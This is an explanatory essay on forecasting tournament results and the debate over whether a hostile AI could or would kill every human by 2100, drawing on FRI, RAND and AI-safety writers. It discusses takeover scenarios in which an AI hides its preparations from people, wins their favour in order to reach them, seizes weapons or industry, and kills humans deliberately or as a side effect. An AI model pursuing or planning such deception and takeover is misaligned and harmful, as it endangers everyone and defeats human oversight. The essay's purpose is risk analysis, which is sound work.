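# The superforecasters' objection that AI would struggle to kill every human by 2100

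## What the tournament asked and what forecasters answered

Even a hostile and very capable AI would struggle to kill every human, because people live almost everywhere, including on small islands and in deserts and forests where it would have little reason to look for them. Someone who accepts this can expect AI to do enormous harm before 2100 and still put the chance of human extinction well below 1%.

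Several teams of forecasters made that argument in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran from June to October 2022. FRI studies how people make predictions and how to improve them. Before the tournament, many of the probabilities people cited were one person's opinion. For example, the philosopher Toby Ord gave a widely quoted 10% chance of existential catastrophe from AI within about a century in *The Precipice* (2020). FRI's research director, Ezra Karger, told Rodriguez and Harris (2024), in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, that the organizers wanted to know whether a large group of experts and proven forecasters would give similar numbers.

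### How the tournament worked

FRI recruited 169 people. Of these, 89 were superforecasters, generalists with a record of accurate short-run forecasts, mostly on geopolitics and economics. The other 80 were domain experts, who knew a particular risk such as AI, nuclear war or pandemics. (Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results together with FRI, gives these two figures the wrong way round; the tables in the same post count 88 superforecasters on the AI questions.)

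The tournament had four stages. First, each person forecast without seeing anyone else's numbers. FRI then put superforecasters in teams with other superforecasters, and experts with other experts, and asked them to revise their forecasts. In the third stage, it merged superforecaster teams with expert teams and let them argue. In the last stage, each team looked at the other teams' forecasts and could revise again. Teams also wrote rationales summarizing their members' arguments, and the point about remote populations comes from those.

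A tournament can reward accurate forecasts about 2024 in 2024, but a promise of ten dollars in 2100 would not make anyone think harder about the long-run questions. For those, FRI used a method called reciprocal scoring. Each forecaster gave a personal probability and also predicted what the superforecasters and the experts would say. The closer those predictions came to the groups' real answers, the higher the score. The method is meant to make forecasters work out where the evidence points, because that should be the best way to guess the considered view of a well-informed group. This depends heavily on the group, since someone who has to guess what a random New Yorker thinks about a hard question may do best to say 50%.

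Karger described a test of the method on 1,500 members of the public. A third just gave forecasts, a third earned money for accuracy against the real outcome, and a third earned money for matching superforecasters. The second and third groups did about equally well, and both beat the first. But all the questions were short-run. In the XPT, forecasters were rewarded only for their guesses about other people's forecasts, and earned nothing for the accuracy of their personal forecasts, which are the source of the headline probabilities.

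### The questions and the medians

FRI set two thresholds. An AI catastrophe meant that AI caused the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within five years. On extinction, FRI asked for the probability that AI "will cause human extinction or reduce the global population below 5,000". Forecasters answered both questions for 2030, 2050 and 2100. Hadshar reports these medians:

| | 2030 | 2050 | 2100 |
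|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe, AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction, superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction, AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The extinction threshold is extremely hard to meet. With eight billion people alive, 5,000 survivors would be one person in 1.6 million. An AI that killed 99.9% of humanity would not meet the threshold, because eight million people would still be alive.

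Dividing the extinction median by the catastrophe median gives a rough idea of how likely each group thought an AI catastrophe was to cause human extinction, though a ratio of medians need not match any individual's view. For 2100, the ratio is about 18% for superforecasters and 25% for AI experts, so most of the gap between their extinction forecasts is already present at the 10% threshold. For 2050, the ratios are much further apart, at 4% and 22%.

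Superforecasters gave a 4% chance of nuclear catastrophe by 2100 and a 0.074% chance of nuclear extinction, a ratio of about 2%. They thought nuclear war was nearly twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity, but that AI was about five times as likely as nuclear war to kill nearly everyone. Any weight they gave to remote islands was therefore much smaller for AI than for nuclear war.

### What changes if AGI arrives

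A low forecast of human extinction from AI by 2100 could just mean that the forecaster doesn't expect sufficiently powerful AI by then. To try to account for this, FRI asked participants after the tournament to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI) had arisen by 2070. It defined AGI as AI that can cheaply replace human labor or that transforms society as deeply as such AI would.

Among the 78 superforecasters who answered, the median probability of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the median for extinction by 2200 was 3%. Among the AI experts who answered, the median for 2100 rose from 2% to 6%, and the median for 2200 was 7%.

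Timelines clearly matter here. In the same survey, the median superforecaster gave only a 13% chance of AGI by 2070. Multiplying this by the superforecasters' 1% forecast conditional on AGI gives 0.13%, more than half of the original 0.225%. But that 1% is still only a sixth of the experts' figure, so doubt about AGI was not the only reason the superforecasters' forecasts were low. Other possible reasons are the difficulty of killing everyone and optimism about safety research or regulation.

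The gap is much narrower for extinction by 2200, where the experts' estimate is a little over twice the superforecasters'. A good part of their disagreement about a world with AGI is therefore about how soon extinction would happen.

Part of the apparent rise may come from a change in wording. In the follow-up question, FRI asked about "human extinction" without saying that AI had to cause it, and gave no population threshold. In the main tournament, the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 from all causes was already 1%.

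### How far to trust the numbers

In public comments afterwards, participants complained about the quality of the discussion. Some described teams in which only a minority said anything, and one recalled forecasters who gave an event a higher probability of happening by 2030 than by 2050, which is impossible. These are anecdotes, but Karger, who followed the discussions as an administrator, partly agreed. Karger thought that some exchanges were excellent, that others were like two ten-year-olds arguing about something they didn't understand, and that FRI had asked too many questions. More experts than superforecasters dropped out, but Karger doubted that this affected the final medians much, because those who stayed barely changed their minds.

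The selection of experts is a bigger issue. FRI advertised through professional networks and chose the experts from about 500 applicants, so they are a convenience sample of people willing to spend four months on forecasting. According to FRI's tournament report, 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI extinction is common, compared with 9% of superforecasters. A broader sample of AI researchers might well have given a lower median. However, the experts weren't gloomier about everything. The two groups gave almost the same figure, about 0.004%, for extinction from natural causes such as asteroids, for which a historical base rate exists.

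Anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first number one sees, may also have affected the forecasts. The background material for the AI questions listed earlier estimates, most of them around 5%, and the experts ended up at 3%, though that could be a coincidence. When FRI changed the format of the question in a separate survey of the public, the median estimate for extinction fell from 5% to one in 15 million. Karger says researchers do not yet know how to get good forecasts of very unlikely events. The difference between 0.38% and 0.1% should probably not carry much weight.

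Reciprocal scores weakly support the lower estimates. The best-scoring fifth of superforecasters had a median of 0.088% for AI extinction by 2100, and the best-scoring fifth of AI experts, only five people, had 0.24%. Superforecasters outscored experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. They are a small community and have discussed forecasts with one another for years, which would give them that advantage even without better judgment.

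Nobody has a track record on questions that take eight decades to resolve. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of argument. They suspect that participants looked for evidence to confirm what they already believed when feedback that might embarrass them was further off. The people most worried about AI gave unusually extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and they overestimated how worried others were.

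### How the short-run AI forecasts have fared

Some of the tournament's shorter-term questions now have answers, and both superforecasters and domain experts did badly on the ones about AI progress. *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025) reviews the first 38 questions to resolve, out of 172. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, an outcome to which superforecasters had given a 2.3% probability and domain experts 8.6%. Three other questions concerned scores on the AI benchmarks MATH (competition problems), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and QuALITY (comprehension of long texts). Across all four questions, superforecasters gave the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%.

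The review gives little support for trusting the experts on extinction too. Over all the resolved questions, which also covered energy, climate and weapons, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. When FRI compared each participant's short-run accuracy with their views on long-run risk, the correlations were all close to zero.

Superforecasters have since come to expect advanced AI sooner. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports one round of its regular survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. It defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. The median superforecaster gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed, and, if so, expected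 it in 2047. The experts' median year was 2050. In 2022, superforecasters had expected advanced AI in 2060 and experts in 2046. The definitions and panels differ, so the exact shift means little, but superforecasters as a group no longer seem to think AGI is remote. The 1% they gave on the assumption of AGI is now arguably more relevant than the original 0.38%.

Their newest figures on harm from AI concern a far lower threshold than extinction. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median superforecaster gave a 70% chance, and the median expert 62%, that by the end of 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. A forecaster can consistently expect such an event and think extinction very unlikely.

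What do the missed benchmarks imply for the claim that killing everyone is hard? The chance of deliberate extinction by AI can be written as a product of three terms:

P(extinction) = P(powerful AI arrives in time) × P(it turns on humanity, if it arrives) × P(it kills all but 5,000 people, if it tries)

Olympiad medals and benchmark scores are mainly evidence about the first term, while the objection is about the third. A forecaster could have been wrong about every benchmark on FRI's list and still be right that an AI would have trouble finding the last inhabitants of a remote island chain. The post-tournament survey in effect set the first term to one, and superforecasters still answered 1%.

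However, the terms are not fully independent. How hard it is to reach everyone depends on how capable the AI is, and people who underestimated what AI would do in mathematics may also be underestimating what it could do elsewhere. An earlier arrival also leaves more time. An AI that appears in 2047 has 53 years to kill everyone before 2100, compared with 40 for one that appears in 2060. The superforecasters' median tripled when FRI moved the deadline from 2100 to 2200, so they evidently thought extra time mattered.

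## Why forecasters thought killing everyone would be so hard

No team in the XPT wrote out the whole case for thinking extinction hard. The passages that Hadshar reproduces from the team rationales are mostly a sentence or two long. Put together, they come to five claims:

1. Nuclear weapons, pathogens and other known means would leave many people alive.
2. People live all over the planet, and the last ones would cost the most to reach.
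3. An AI would have no reason to pay that cost, because remote groups do not threaten it.
4. People would fight back and adapt.
5. All of this would have to happen before 2100.

A forecaster can accept some of these arguments without the others. One might expect a hostile AI to want every human dead but fail because of the logistics, while another might think the logistics manageable but expect the AI to stop once nobody could threaten it.

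FRI heard the same arguments at greater length in a follow-up study in April and May 2023. Eleven skeptics, nine of them superforecasters, spent eight weeks arguing about AI risk with eleven people who were much more concerned. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) quotes the participants under pseudonyms.

### What known weapons would leave behind

One of the skeptics thought an all-out nuclear war with today's stockpiles was highly likely to kill 60% of humanity but unlikely to kill 99.99%, and expected much the same of an engineered virus or a chemical weapon. The superforecasters' median forecasts from 2022 fit this view. For engineered pathogens, they gave a 0.8% chance of a catastrophe by 2100 and a 0.01% chance of extinction.

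The arithmetic behind these judgments is simple. With eight billion people alive at the start:

| Share of humanity killed | Survivors | Survivors as a multiple of the XPT's 5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 3.2 billion | 640,000 |
| 99% | 80 million | 16,000 |
| 99.99% | 800,000 | 160 |
| 99.9999% | 8,000 | 1.6 |
| 99.99994% | 4,800 | just under 1 |

An AI that killed 60% of whoever was left, again and again, would need sixteen rounds to get below 5,000.

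These numbers can be misleading, though, because two independent catastrophes that each killed 99.99% of the people alive at the time would together leave only about 80 survivors. The first would fall short by a factor of 160, but the second would more than make up the difference. The forecasters' case therefore depends on the catastrophes not being independent. People who survived a first attack would probably have done so because they were remote, well hidden or resistant to the disease, and some of those advantages would also help them survive a second.

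The follow-up study also used a different threshold. Its definition of existential catastrophe included a population that stays below one million for at least a million years. A disaster that left 800,000 survivors would count only if humanity never recovered. Blake, one of the skeptics, thought this was possible but was clearly not convinced.

### The last people are the hardest to reach

Team 339 (FRI identified the teams by number) called the difficulty of killing all but 5,000 people "perhaps the most common argument against AI extinction". Its members thought that tracking down enough people would take enormous resources, even for a superintelligent AI that was already killing humans. Team 338 argued that strikes on cities could kill most of the population, but the surviving groups would be scattered, and each would be harder to find than the last.

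Several forecasters pointed to remote or isolated populations. Team 344 put the population of the Sahara at two million and the number of people in uncontacted tribes at about ten thousand. Among the skeptics, Ike estimated that about 75% of people in Papua New Guinea live by subsistence in rural areas, so more than seven million people would be left if only they survived. Claire cited Iqaluit, the capital of the Canadian territory of Nunavut, and put its population at close to ten thousand. People can reach the city only by air or sea.

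Some of these figures are rough. Canada's 2021 census counted 7,429 people in Iqaluit, about a quarter fewer than Claire's number. Errors hardly matter for the larger populations. If team 344 had overstated the Sahara's population a hundredfold, the true figure would still be four times the 5,000-person threshold. Errors matter more for the uncontacted tribes, who number only twice the threshold in total. Team 342 argued that a single fully isolated tribe would be enough for humanity to survive the worst possible bioweapon. That may be true, but a single tribe would almost certainly have fewer than 5,000 members, so the question would have resolved as extinction under the XPT's rules.

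Remote places are also not necessarily self-sufficient. Iqaluit, which people can reach only by air or sea, gets its fuel and much of its food the same way, and would be a much more dangerous place to live without ships or aircraft. The farmers of Papua New Guinea are a better example, since they already feed themselves. *Extinction of the human species*, a scholarly review of possible causes, says that to cause extinction, a catastrophe would have to kill virtually everyone across a wide range of environments, but could leave a few survivors if they were unable to sustain themselves or have children.

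### RAND's attempt to find a way

In May 2025, the RAND Corporation, an American research organization, published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, the fullest independent test of these claims about weapons and dispersal. Michael Vermeer, who proposed the project, describes it in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* in Scientific American. His team was made up of a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician, who all doubted that forecasts of the probability of human extinction from AI were much use to policymakers.

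The researchers started from a hypothesis close to the superforecasters' view, that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, numerous and widely dispersed. They tried to disprove it by working through how an AI might exploit nuclear weapons, pathogens and climate change. They counted only the death of every human as extinction, a stricter standard than the XPT's, and did not ask whether an AI would want to kill everyone.

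The forecasters' objection is strong for nuclear weapons. The team found no plausible way for an AI to cause extinction with them, even if it could launch all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads. There are too few to target everyone directly or to contaminate all the usable farmland, and the fires would put less ash into the air than the impact that killed the dinosaurs. Others still count nuclear war among this century's extinction threats, including a *Lancet* study covered in Common Dreams' *'Malicious Use' of AI, Nuclear War Pose Extinction Threat to Humanity* (2026), but that study also rates the likelihood as low.

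RAND could not rule out extinction from pathogens, though it also could not show that this was likely. Vermeer uses the same arithmetic as above to note that more than 800,000 people would survive a disease that is 99.99% lethal. However, the team concluded that near-total lethality was probably achievable, and that an AI could help spread the diseases quickly around the world. Some communities would isolate themselves as soon as they understood what was happening, and the AI would then have to reach them by other means. The claim that known means fall short is therefore weaker for pathogens, and the objection depends much more on how widely people are dispersed.

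Dispersal gives little protection in the climate scenario, because a change to the whole atmosphere reaches everyone, including people in the Sahara and Iqaluit, while a bomb or an infection has to reach each group separately. The RAND team judged that people would survive ordinary global warming, if necessary by moving to the poles. But industry can make greenhouse gases far more potent than carbon dioxide, and enough of them would leave nowhere habitable. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* quotes the RAND report as calling this "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis". RAND added that it was unclear how AI would be instrumental in such a plan, and someone would have to hide a very large industrial effort from the world.

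The researchers also considered combined threats. A pathogen would not need to kill nearly everyone if nuclear strikes then hit the places where survivors gathered. A small group of survivors would also be more vulnerable to the next natural disaster. Both points count against treating 800,000 survivors as a safe margin.

According to Vermeer, an AI would need four things to succeed:

- the objective of causing human extinction;
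- control over the physical systems that create the threat, such as weapons or chemical plants;
- the ability to persuade people to help, and to hide what it was doing for long enough;
- the ability to keep going without humans to support it.

The RAND team concluded that an AI lacking any one of these would fail. The XPT teams largely overlooked the last requirement. AI now depends on power stations, data centers and the people who maintain them, and the RAND team expected this infrastructure to shut down if enough people died. An AI that struck too early could disable itself while most people in remote areas were still alive. To avoid this, it would need capable robots, or human helpers whom it kept alive until the end.

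RAND's work supports the forecasters' view that extinction would be immensely difficult and that none of the three routes would lead to it by accident. It gives less support to a forecast as low as 0.38%. Vermeer's team put no probability on any scenario, and Vermeer thinks it plausible that someone will build an AI with all four capabilities, perhaps unintentionally. The team also studied only three familiar threats, so its findings are little help in judging technologies that an advanced AI might invent.

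### Why would an AI bother?

Unlike RAND, the XPT teams considered motive. They usually argued that an AI might attack the people who could switch it off, but that hunter-gatherers and subsistence farmers are not among them. Team 343 argued that nobody would expect an AI at war with humanity to exterminate the world's raccoons, which pose no threat to it, and that the same was true of people living tribal lives in Papua New Guinea. Since far more than 5,000 people live in such places, the AI would have to hunt them down deliberately and would gain nothing by it.

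Team 339 extended the argument to the "paperclip maximizer", a thought experiment about an AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible and which treats everything, including people, as raw material. The team thought even this AI would be unlikely to search every small island and jungle village for human bodies to use.

Some of the skeptics doubted that an AI would find killing everyone worth the effort. Ike asked why an AI able to destroy 60% of humanity would fear the other 40%, especially if its power was still growing. Flint thought that extinction required an AI to see humans as so much worse than worthless that they deserved "maximum persistent effort to extinguish". Subjugation, or mass death through carelessness, seemed much more likely.

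This is a good argument that an AI that kills people because they are dangerous should stop once the dangerous ones are dead. It applies less to an AI that makes the planet uninhabitable for other reasons. Ike partly acknowledged this by pointing out that humans have driven many species extinct without meaning to. Raccoons also favor the argument as an example because they do well around people.

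The argument also depends on what share of its resources an AI would need to kill everyone. Pascal, a concerned participant, asked Flint whether it would matter if the share were less than 0.1%. Flint agreed that it would. Claire, who had been comparing humans to ants, wondered whether people might get rid of all ants if it took so little of their resources.

### Resistance, and the time it takes

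The forecasters expected people to fight back. Team 336 argued that while an AI that had decided to kill everyone was still taking over mines, chip supply chains and robot factories, armed forces would try to destroy what it was building. The United States has forces around the world, underwater and to some extent in space, and Russia, China, India, Israel and Pakistan also have serious capabilities. Ike added intelligence agencies and corporations to the list of the AI's opponents, and thought humans might have other AIs, nearly as capable, on their side.

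Team 342 pointed out that AI would help defenders as well as attackers. Small killer drones may be very vulnerable to the anti-drone weapons now in development, and the technology that makes a worse bioweapon possible may also make countermeasures easier. The team conceded that drone defenses would lag by some years and that vaccines would take time to produce at scale.

Armies could stop an AI before it had the means to kill billions, while remoteness could still protect a Pacific village after the armies had lost. But armies need warning to act, and for this reason RAND counted concealment among the things an AI would need. Team 336's scenario assumes that governments notice the AI's preparations and recognize them as hostile.

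Ash, another skeptic, thought that for AI to kill everyone, the change would have to come extremely fast, because humans are adaptable and unlikely to "just sit in place and die". But a sudden attack on the cities would leave scattered survivors who knew of the threat, and they would have time to hide, organize and strike back while the AI searched for them.

The 2100 deadline makes this harder still. Team 337 emphasized that an AI would have to kill eight billion people or more within 78 years, counting from 2022, when no such AI existed. Blake compared forecasting extinction by 2100 to predicting that a car will crash between mile markers 1 and 1.1, rather than just that it will crash. Blake also noted that if a virus killed nearly everyone but a few people survived for another twenty years, the question could still resolve as no extinction.

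The deadline can make a large difference to a forecast. Blake put the chance of an AI existential catastrophe by 2100 at about one in a thousand, but gave 4% for extinction by 2200 on another forecasting platform. The two questions aren't quite the same, so the fortyfold difference is only a rough guide. A 2100 deadline can justify a low forecast, but it doesn't reduce the risk after that date. A comment under Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* points out that an AI that had already taken control would be in no hurry.

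### "It could not" and "it would not bother"

The rationales often mix two claims: that an AI could not kill everyone even if it tried, and that it would not try because the last few million people would not be worth the trouble. Team 339 moved from the first to the second within a few lines, arguing that killing nearly everyone would take so many resources that the AI "would have to be explicitly focused on causing human extinction".

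The skeptics tended to think that an AI was about ten times as likely to kill 60% of humanity as 99.99%. In the follow-up study, Pascal asked whether this was because of what the AI would be able to do or what it would want to do. Ash and Gus said it was mainly ability, and Blake and Ike said it was both.

The difference between "it could not" and "it would not bother" matters most when forecasters imagine a more capable AI. More capability makes the first claim harder to defend. Its effect on the second is less clear, since a very powerful AI has less to fear from survivors but can also kill them with less effort. Kim, a skeptic, argued that a more powerful AI has less need to exterminate people, so the systems most likely to succeed are the least likely to try. This argument works only if the AI's reasons for killing the survivors shrink faster than the effort it would take.

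The two claims also call for different evidence. Researchers can study whether people would survive a nuclear war, as RAND did, without knowing anything about an AI's goals. To judge whether an AI would stop after killing 99% of people, they would have to predict its goals.

To keep the claims apart, one can split the last term of the earlier formula in two:

P(hostile AI kills all but 5,000) = P(it tries to kill everyone) × P(it succeeds, if it tries)

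Suppose one forecaster thinks a hostile AI has an 80% chance of trying to kill everyone and a 5% chance of succeeding if it tries, while another thinks those chances are 5% and 80%. Both put the chance of extinction at 4%. If they then learned that such an AI could certainly reach every island and village, the first forecaster's estimate would rise to 80%, but the second's only to 5%.

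## How people who expect extinction reply

People who think extinction is more likely dispute both claims, arguing that an AI could reach everyone and might have good reason to. They also argue that it could kill everyone without trying to. Some of these replies come from the concerned group in FRI's follow-up study, and others from AI researchers' public writing.

### Making people easier to reach

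The forecasters who brought up Iqaluit and the Sahara were describing where people live now. Pascal, one of the concerned participants in the study by Rosenberg and colleagues, expected an AI to become capable of causing extinction only after a period of extraordinary economic growth. The AI could use that period to prepare. It might win enough public favor to build a world in which very few people lived anywhere inaccessible. Even those people would be easier to reach than remote communities are today, and the AI would know exactly where they were.

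This reply counters the premise that the last people would be the hardest to reach. It also weakens the premise that people would fight back, since few would resist an AI that was making them richer. Much of the preparation would look like ordinary development, such as building roads, clinics and satellite connections. People who refuse contact would be the hardest to deal with. The AI would not have to persuade them to move, but it would have to find and reach them.

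In Pascal's timetable, annual growth rises from 15% to more than 100% within one to ten years, and the ability to cause an existential catastrophe follows within another one to ten. FRI asked both groups how likely it was that world GDP would grow by more than 15% in any year by 2070. The concerned group's median was 43% and the skeptics' was 2%, and every skeptic gave a lower probability than every concerned participant. Skeptics expected that many less common tasks would still need people and that robotics would progress slowly. Ash added that anything an AI invented would take time to deploy.

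Participants also disagreed about whether such growth would be a bad sign. Ten of the 22 thought it would raise the risk of existential catastrophe, eight thought it would lower the risk, and four expected no effect. Stella, in the concerned group, thought such growth would mean that humanity had found a way to control very capable AI. Someone could therefore accept Pascal's growth forecast but reject the rest of the scenario.

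### Weapons nobody has thought of

A second reply is that the forecasters considered only the weapons they knew about. Hadshar quotes team 338's rationale, in which some members argued that AGI could develop technologies "not currently contemplated". Ume, a concerned participant, thought a superintelligence might use every method people had suggested and a hundred more at the same time, and that humans should not expect to be able to list them. Riley expected that a very advanced technological civilization would need few resources to cause human extinction, perhaps no more than the equivalent of a small laboratory.

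Vincent thought an AI might not need to be superhuman in most respects. One that was clumsy in the physical world could still wipe out humanity if it was somewhat better than people at hacking, could copy itself and could obtain biological weapons. But Vincent did not explain how the weapons would reach people who have no contact with anyone else, so the argument does not answer the objection about dispersal.

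Gus, a skeptic, readily accepted that an AI could invent new ways to cause extinction, but doubted that computing power would help as much with carrying them out. Gus thought it would still be very hard to kill everyone too quickly for people to respond. Team 343 had made a similar point about killing just a tenth of humanity, arguing that a new weapon takes laboratory work as well as intelligence, and that someone then has to make and deploy it on an enormous scale. Blake thought people could probably build an AI capable of developing extinction-level technology eventually, but probably not in the next 77 years.

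Can an appeal to unknown means support a specific probability? Suppose a forecaster gives a hostile AI a 5% chance of killing everyone with known means, and a separate chance *u* of finding some unknown method that works. Then:

P(it succeeds, if it tries) = 1 − 0.95 × (1 − *u*)

The answer is 14.5% if *u* is 10% and 90.5% if *u* is 90%. It depends almost entirely on *u*, which the argument gives no way to estimate. But the argument does make very low estimates hard to defend, because anyone who puts the chance of success at 0.1% has to be at least 99.9% sure that a superintelligence would not find a method that works.

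Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), think one can be confident about the result without knowing the method. In *Resources for Part II*, on the book's website, they stress that their extinction scenario is not a prediction, and argue that an outcome is often easier to predict than the path to it because many paths lead to the same place. This is clearly true of some contests, such as chess, where anyone can predict that a strong program will beat a beginner without predicting a single move. But that prediction is backed by a long record of such games, and there is no similar record of AIs fighting humanity. Lawfare's review of the book lists whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity among the questions the book leaves unsettled.

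Skeptics also rely on the future being hard to predict. Blake's forecast was based partly on the idea that the world is too complex for anyone's theory of doom to come true. On a call, Wesley, a concerned participant, asked Blake, "Why does the complexity save you?" Wesley could not see why humans should end up fine in 99% of the futures that nobody had predicted. This is a fair challenge to anyone who treats survival as the default. The best answer is probably that a plan to kill everyone fails if people survive in even a few places, though this answer is weaker if the AI can keep trying.

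### Killing everyone as a side effect

The strongest reply is that an AI could kill everyone without looking for them. AISafety.info, a website that answers common questions about AI risk, addresses the XPT argument directly in *Wouldn’t AI takeover leave survivors?* It accepts that an AI might ignore remote populations because they pose no threat, but those people would still have to live on whatever planet the AI left them. Bombs are limited by their blast radius and diseases by immunity, but an industrial civilization that keeps doubling in size has no such limits. It might cover the land with factories and data centers, heat the surface with its waste, block out the Sun to collect its energy, or take the planet apart for materials.

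Some XPT teams had thought of this too. Team 338 imagined an AI that removed oxygen from the atmosphere to stop metal from corroding. Team 343 suggested that an AI might cool the planet because computers run better in the cold. (The team's rationale listed this by mistake among the arguments for a lower forecast.)

As in RAND's climate scenario, remoteness would not protect anyone, and the AI would need no motive to kill harmless people. It then matters much less whether the AI could not hunt everyone down or would not bother to. The two forecasters at the end of the previous section disagreed about this, but both gave a 4% chance that a hostile AI would kill everyone deliberately. If they came to think its industry had a 50% chance of killing everyone in the remaining cases, both would have to raise their estimates to 4% + 96% × 50%, or 52%.

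To illustrate how soon this could happen, the table shows how long an AI's industry would take to raise power use from the human total of about 20 terawatts to 12,000 terawatts, a tenth of the sunlight that Earth absorbs. If the extra power came from nuclear reactors, the waste heat would warm the planet about six times as strongly as a doubling of carbon dioxide. If it came from today's solar panels, they would need more space than all the land on Earth. Some people might survive the heat near the poles, so the table also shows how long a further tenfold rise would take. Industry would then release as much heat as Earth absorbs from the Sun, and nobody could live on the surface.

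| Annual growth in power use | Time to reach 12,000 terawatts | Further time to reach 120,000 terawatts |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | about 220 years | 78 years |
| 30% | 24 years | 9 years |
| 100% (doubling every year) | 9 years | 3 years |

If energy use grew by 3% a year, the side effects would come far too late to matter for a 2100 forecast. Growth starting in 2047, when superforecasters now expect AGI, would have to average about 13% a year to reach 12,000 terawatts by 2100, and about 18% to reach 120,000. The skeptics gave a 2% chance of the world economy growing by more than 15% in at least one year before 2070. Energy use and GDP don't have to rise together, but someone with that view of growth has little reason to worry about waste heat this century.

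The concerned group thought AI was about four times as likely to cause human extinction intentionally as unintentionally. When FRI asked about the two separately, the group's median probabilities by 2100 were 12% and 3%, while the skeptics' were 0.02% and 0.01%. If participants counted industrial side effects as unintentional, which seems the natural reading, then even the people most worried about AI thought it was less likely to cause extinction through side effects than by killing deliberately, which requires a motive.

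### Would an AI spare the survivors?

Soares gives a reason an AI might kill everyone in *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023). People who have just built one superintelligence could build another, which might be a real threat to the first. Soares thinks it would be easier for the AI to get rid of humanity than to watch everyone well enough to prevent this. Vincent made a related argument in the FRI study. He argued that the first AIs able to kill most people would still see humanity as a threat, so they would destroy its centers of power, and might discard the survivors once they had no further use for them.

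Both arguments dispute the premise that remote people are harmless, but they are much stronger for engineers than for subsistence farmers. A village in Papua New Guinea can't make advanced computer chips, and its descendants would need a very long time to learn how. AISafety.info concedes that an AI might leave such people alone as long as they did not start rebuilding civilization. A commenter on Soares's post argued that even several superintelligent guards per human would use only a tiny share of an advanced AI's resources. If so, the AI could wait to see whether these people became a threat.

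Rosenberg and colleagues found that the two groups disagreed strongly about how common dangerous goals would be. Skeptics thought that an AI could have a huge range of possible goals, and that everyone's death would help with few of those goals. Gus put the chance that a superintelligent AI would seek extinction at 15%, and suspected that other skeptics would find this high. Blake said that nobody would try to hunt down every cockroach, since most live nowhere near people. Ash said that violence is often not the simplest way to get something, because it is risky and takes energy and time.

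The concerned participants replied that people could be in the way of almost any goal an AI had. Riley argued that an AI misaligned enough to kill 60% of humanity would probably have no objection to killing the rest, whether to take their resources, to stop minor resistance or as a consequence of building something. Xander thought Earth's resources would be most valuable to an AI before it had expanded into space, so if it could easily kill more than 90% of people, it would do better to kill them than to leave them in control. But killing 90% would still leave 800 million survivors, and the AI would already have most of what it wanted, so Xander's argument gives it much less reason to kill the last million.

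XPT team 337 asked why an AI would confine itself to Earth when there are far more resources elsewhere. Yudkowsky (2024), in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, replies that an AI could take Earth's resources as well. An AI that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors would have to give up about 0.000000045% of its energy to let sunlight through to Earth. Yudkowsky compares this to asking Bernard Arnault for $77 out of a fortune of $170 billion. Arnault could easily afford it, but has no reason to pay. Because the solar system is so large, the AI would give up little by sparing Earth, but it would still have to care at least slightly about doing so.

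The AI researcher Paul Christiano thought an AI might well care enough about humans to spare them. In a comment on Soares's post, he estimated that keeping Earth habitable would delay an AI's expansion by closer to a month than a year, and use between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and people spend far more than that on things they barely care about. Because sparing humans would take so little, even a faint preference for it could save everyone, though a faint dislike of humans could also be enough to kill them. Soares thinks that getting an AI to care even a tiny bit, in a way that lasts as it becomes more capable, is almost as hard as solving AI alignment entirely.

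Christiano thought war between AIs was the most likely cause of human extinction after an AI takeover. A month's delay to spare humans would matter little to an AI with no rivals, but could be fatal to one in an arms race. XPT team 342 had also suggested that AIs fighting over the future might wipe out humans as a by-product. This version of the side-effects argument works even if every AI would slightly prefer people to live.

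In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt expects about half of all people to die if misaligned AIs seize effectively all power, and gives a 25% chance of extinction. Industrial expansion accounts for 15 percentage points of the 25%, the takeover itself for about 5, and an active wish to kill people for 4. Greenblatt thinks an AI would probably care enough to spare people, but might fail to do so because it was impatient, was competing with other AIs, or never got round to such a low priority. One commenter put the chance that an AI would care even slightly at no more than 10–15%, while Greenblatt put it at 85%.

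Greenblatt says these are rough guesses. They also cover a much longer period than the XPT, since they include any extinction within 300 years of the takeover. Still, Greenblatt expects some people to survive in three cases out of four, despite taking AI takeover very seriously and having thought about industrial side effects.

### Recent warnings

Yudkowsky and Soares answer the argument about remote survivors by arguing that an AI would use up the whole planet. On their book's website, in *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, they say the most likely outcome is that the AI "consumes the Earth for resources" and wipes out humanity in the process. Soares told the Clearer Thinking podcast in 2025 that if AIs don't care about people and use the world's resources for their own ends, "we tend to die as a side effect". Living on a remote island would not save anyone from this,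 but as with any argument that extinction would be a side effect, growth would have to be very fast for it to happen before 2100.

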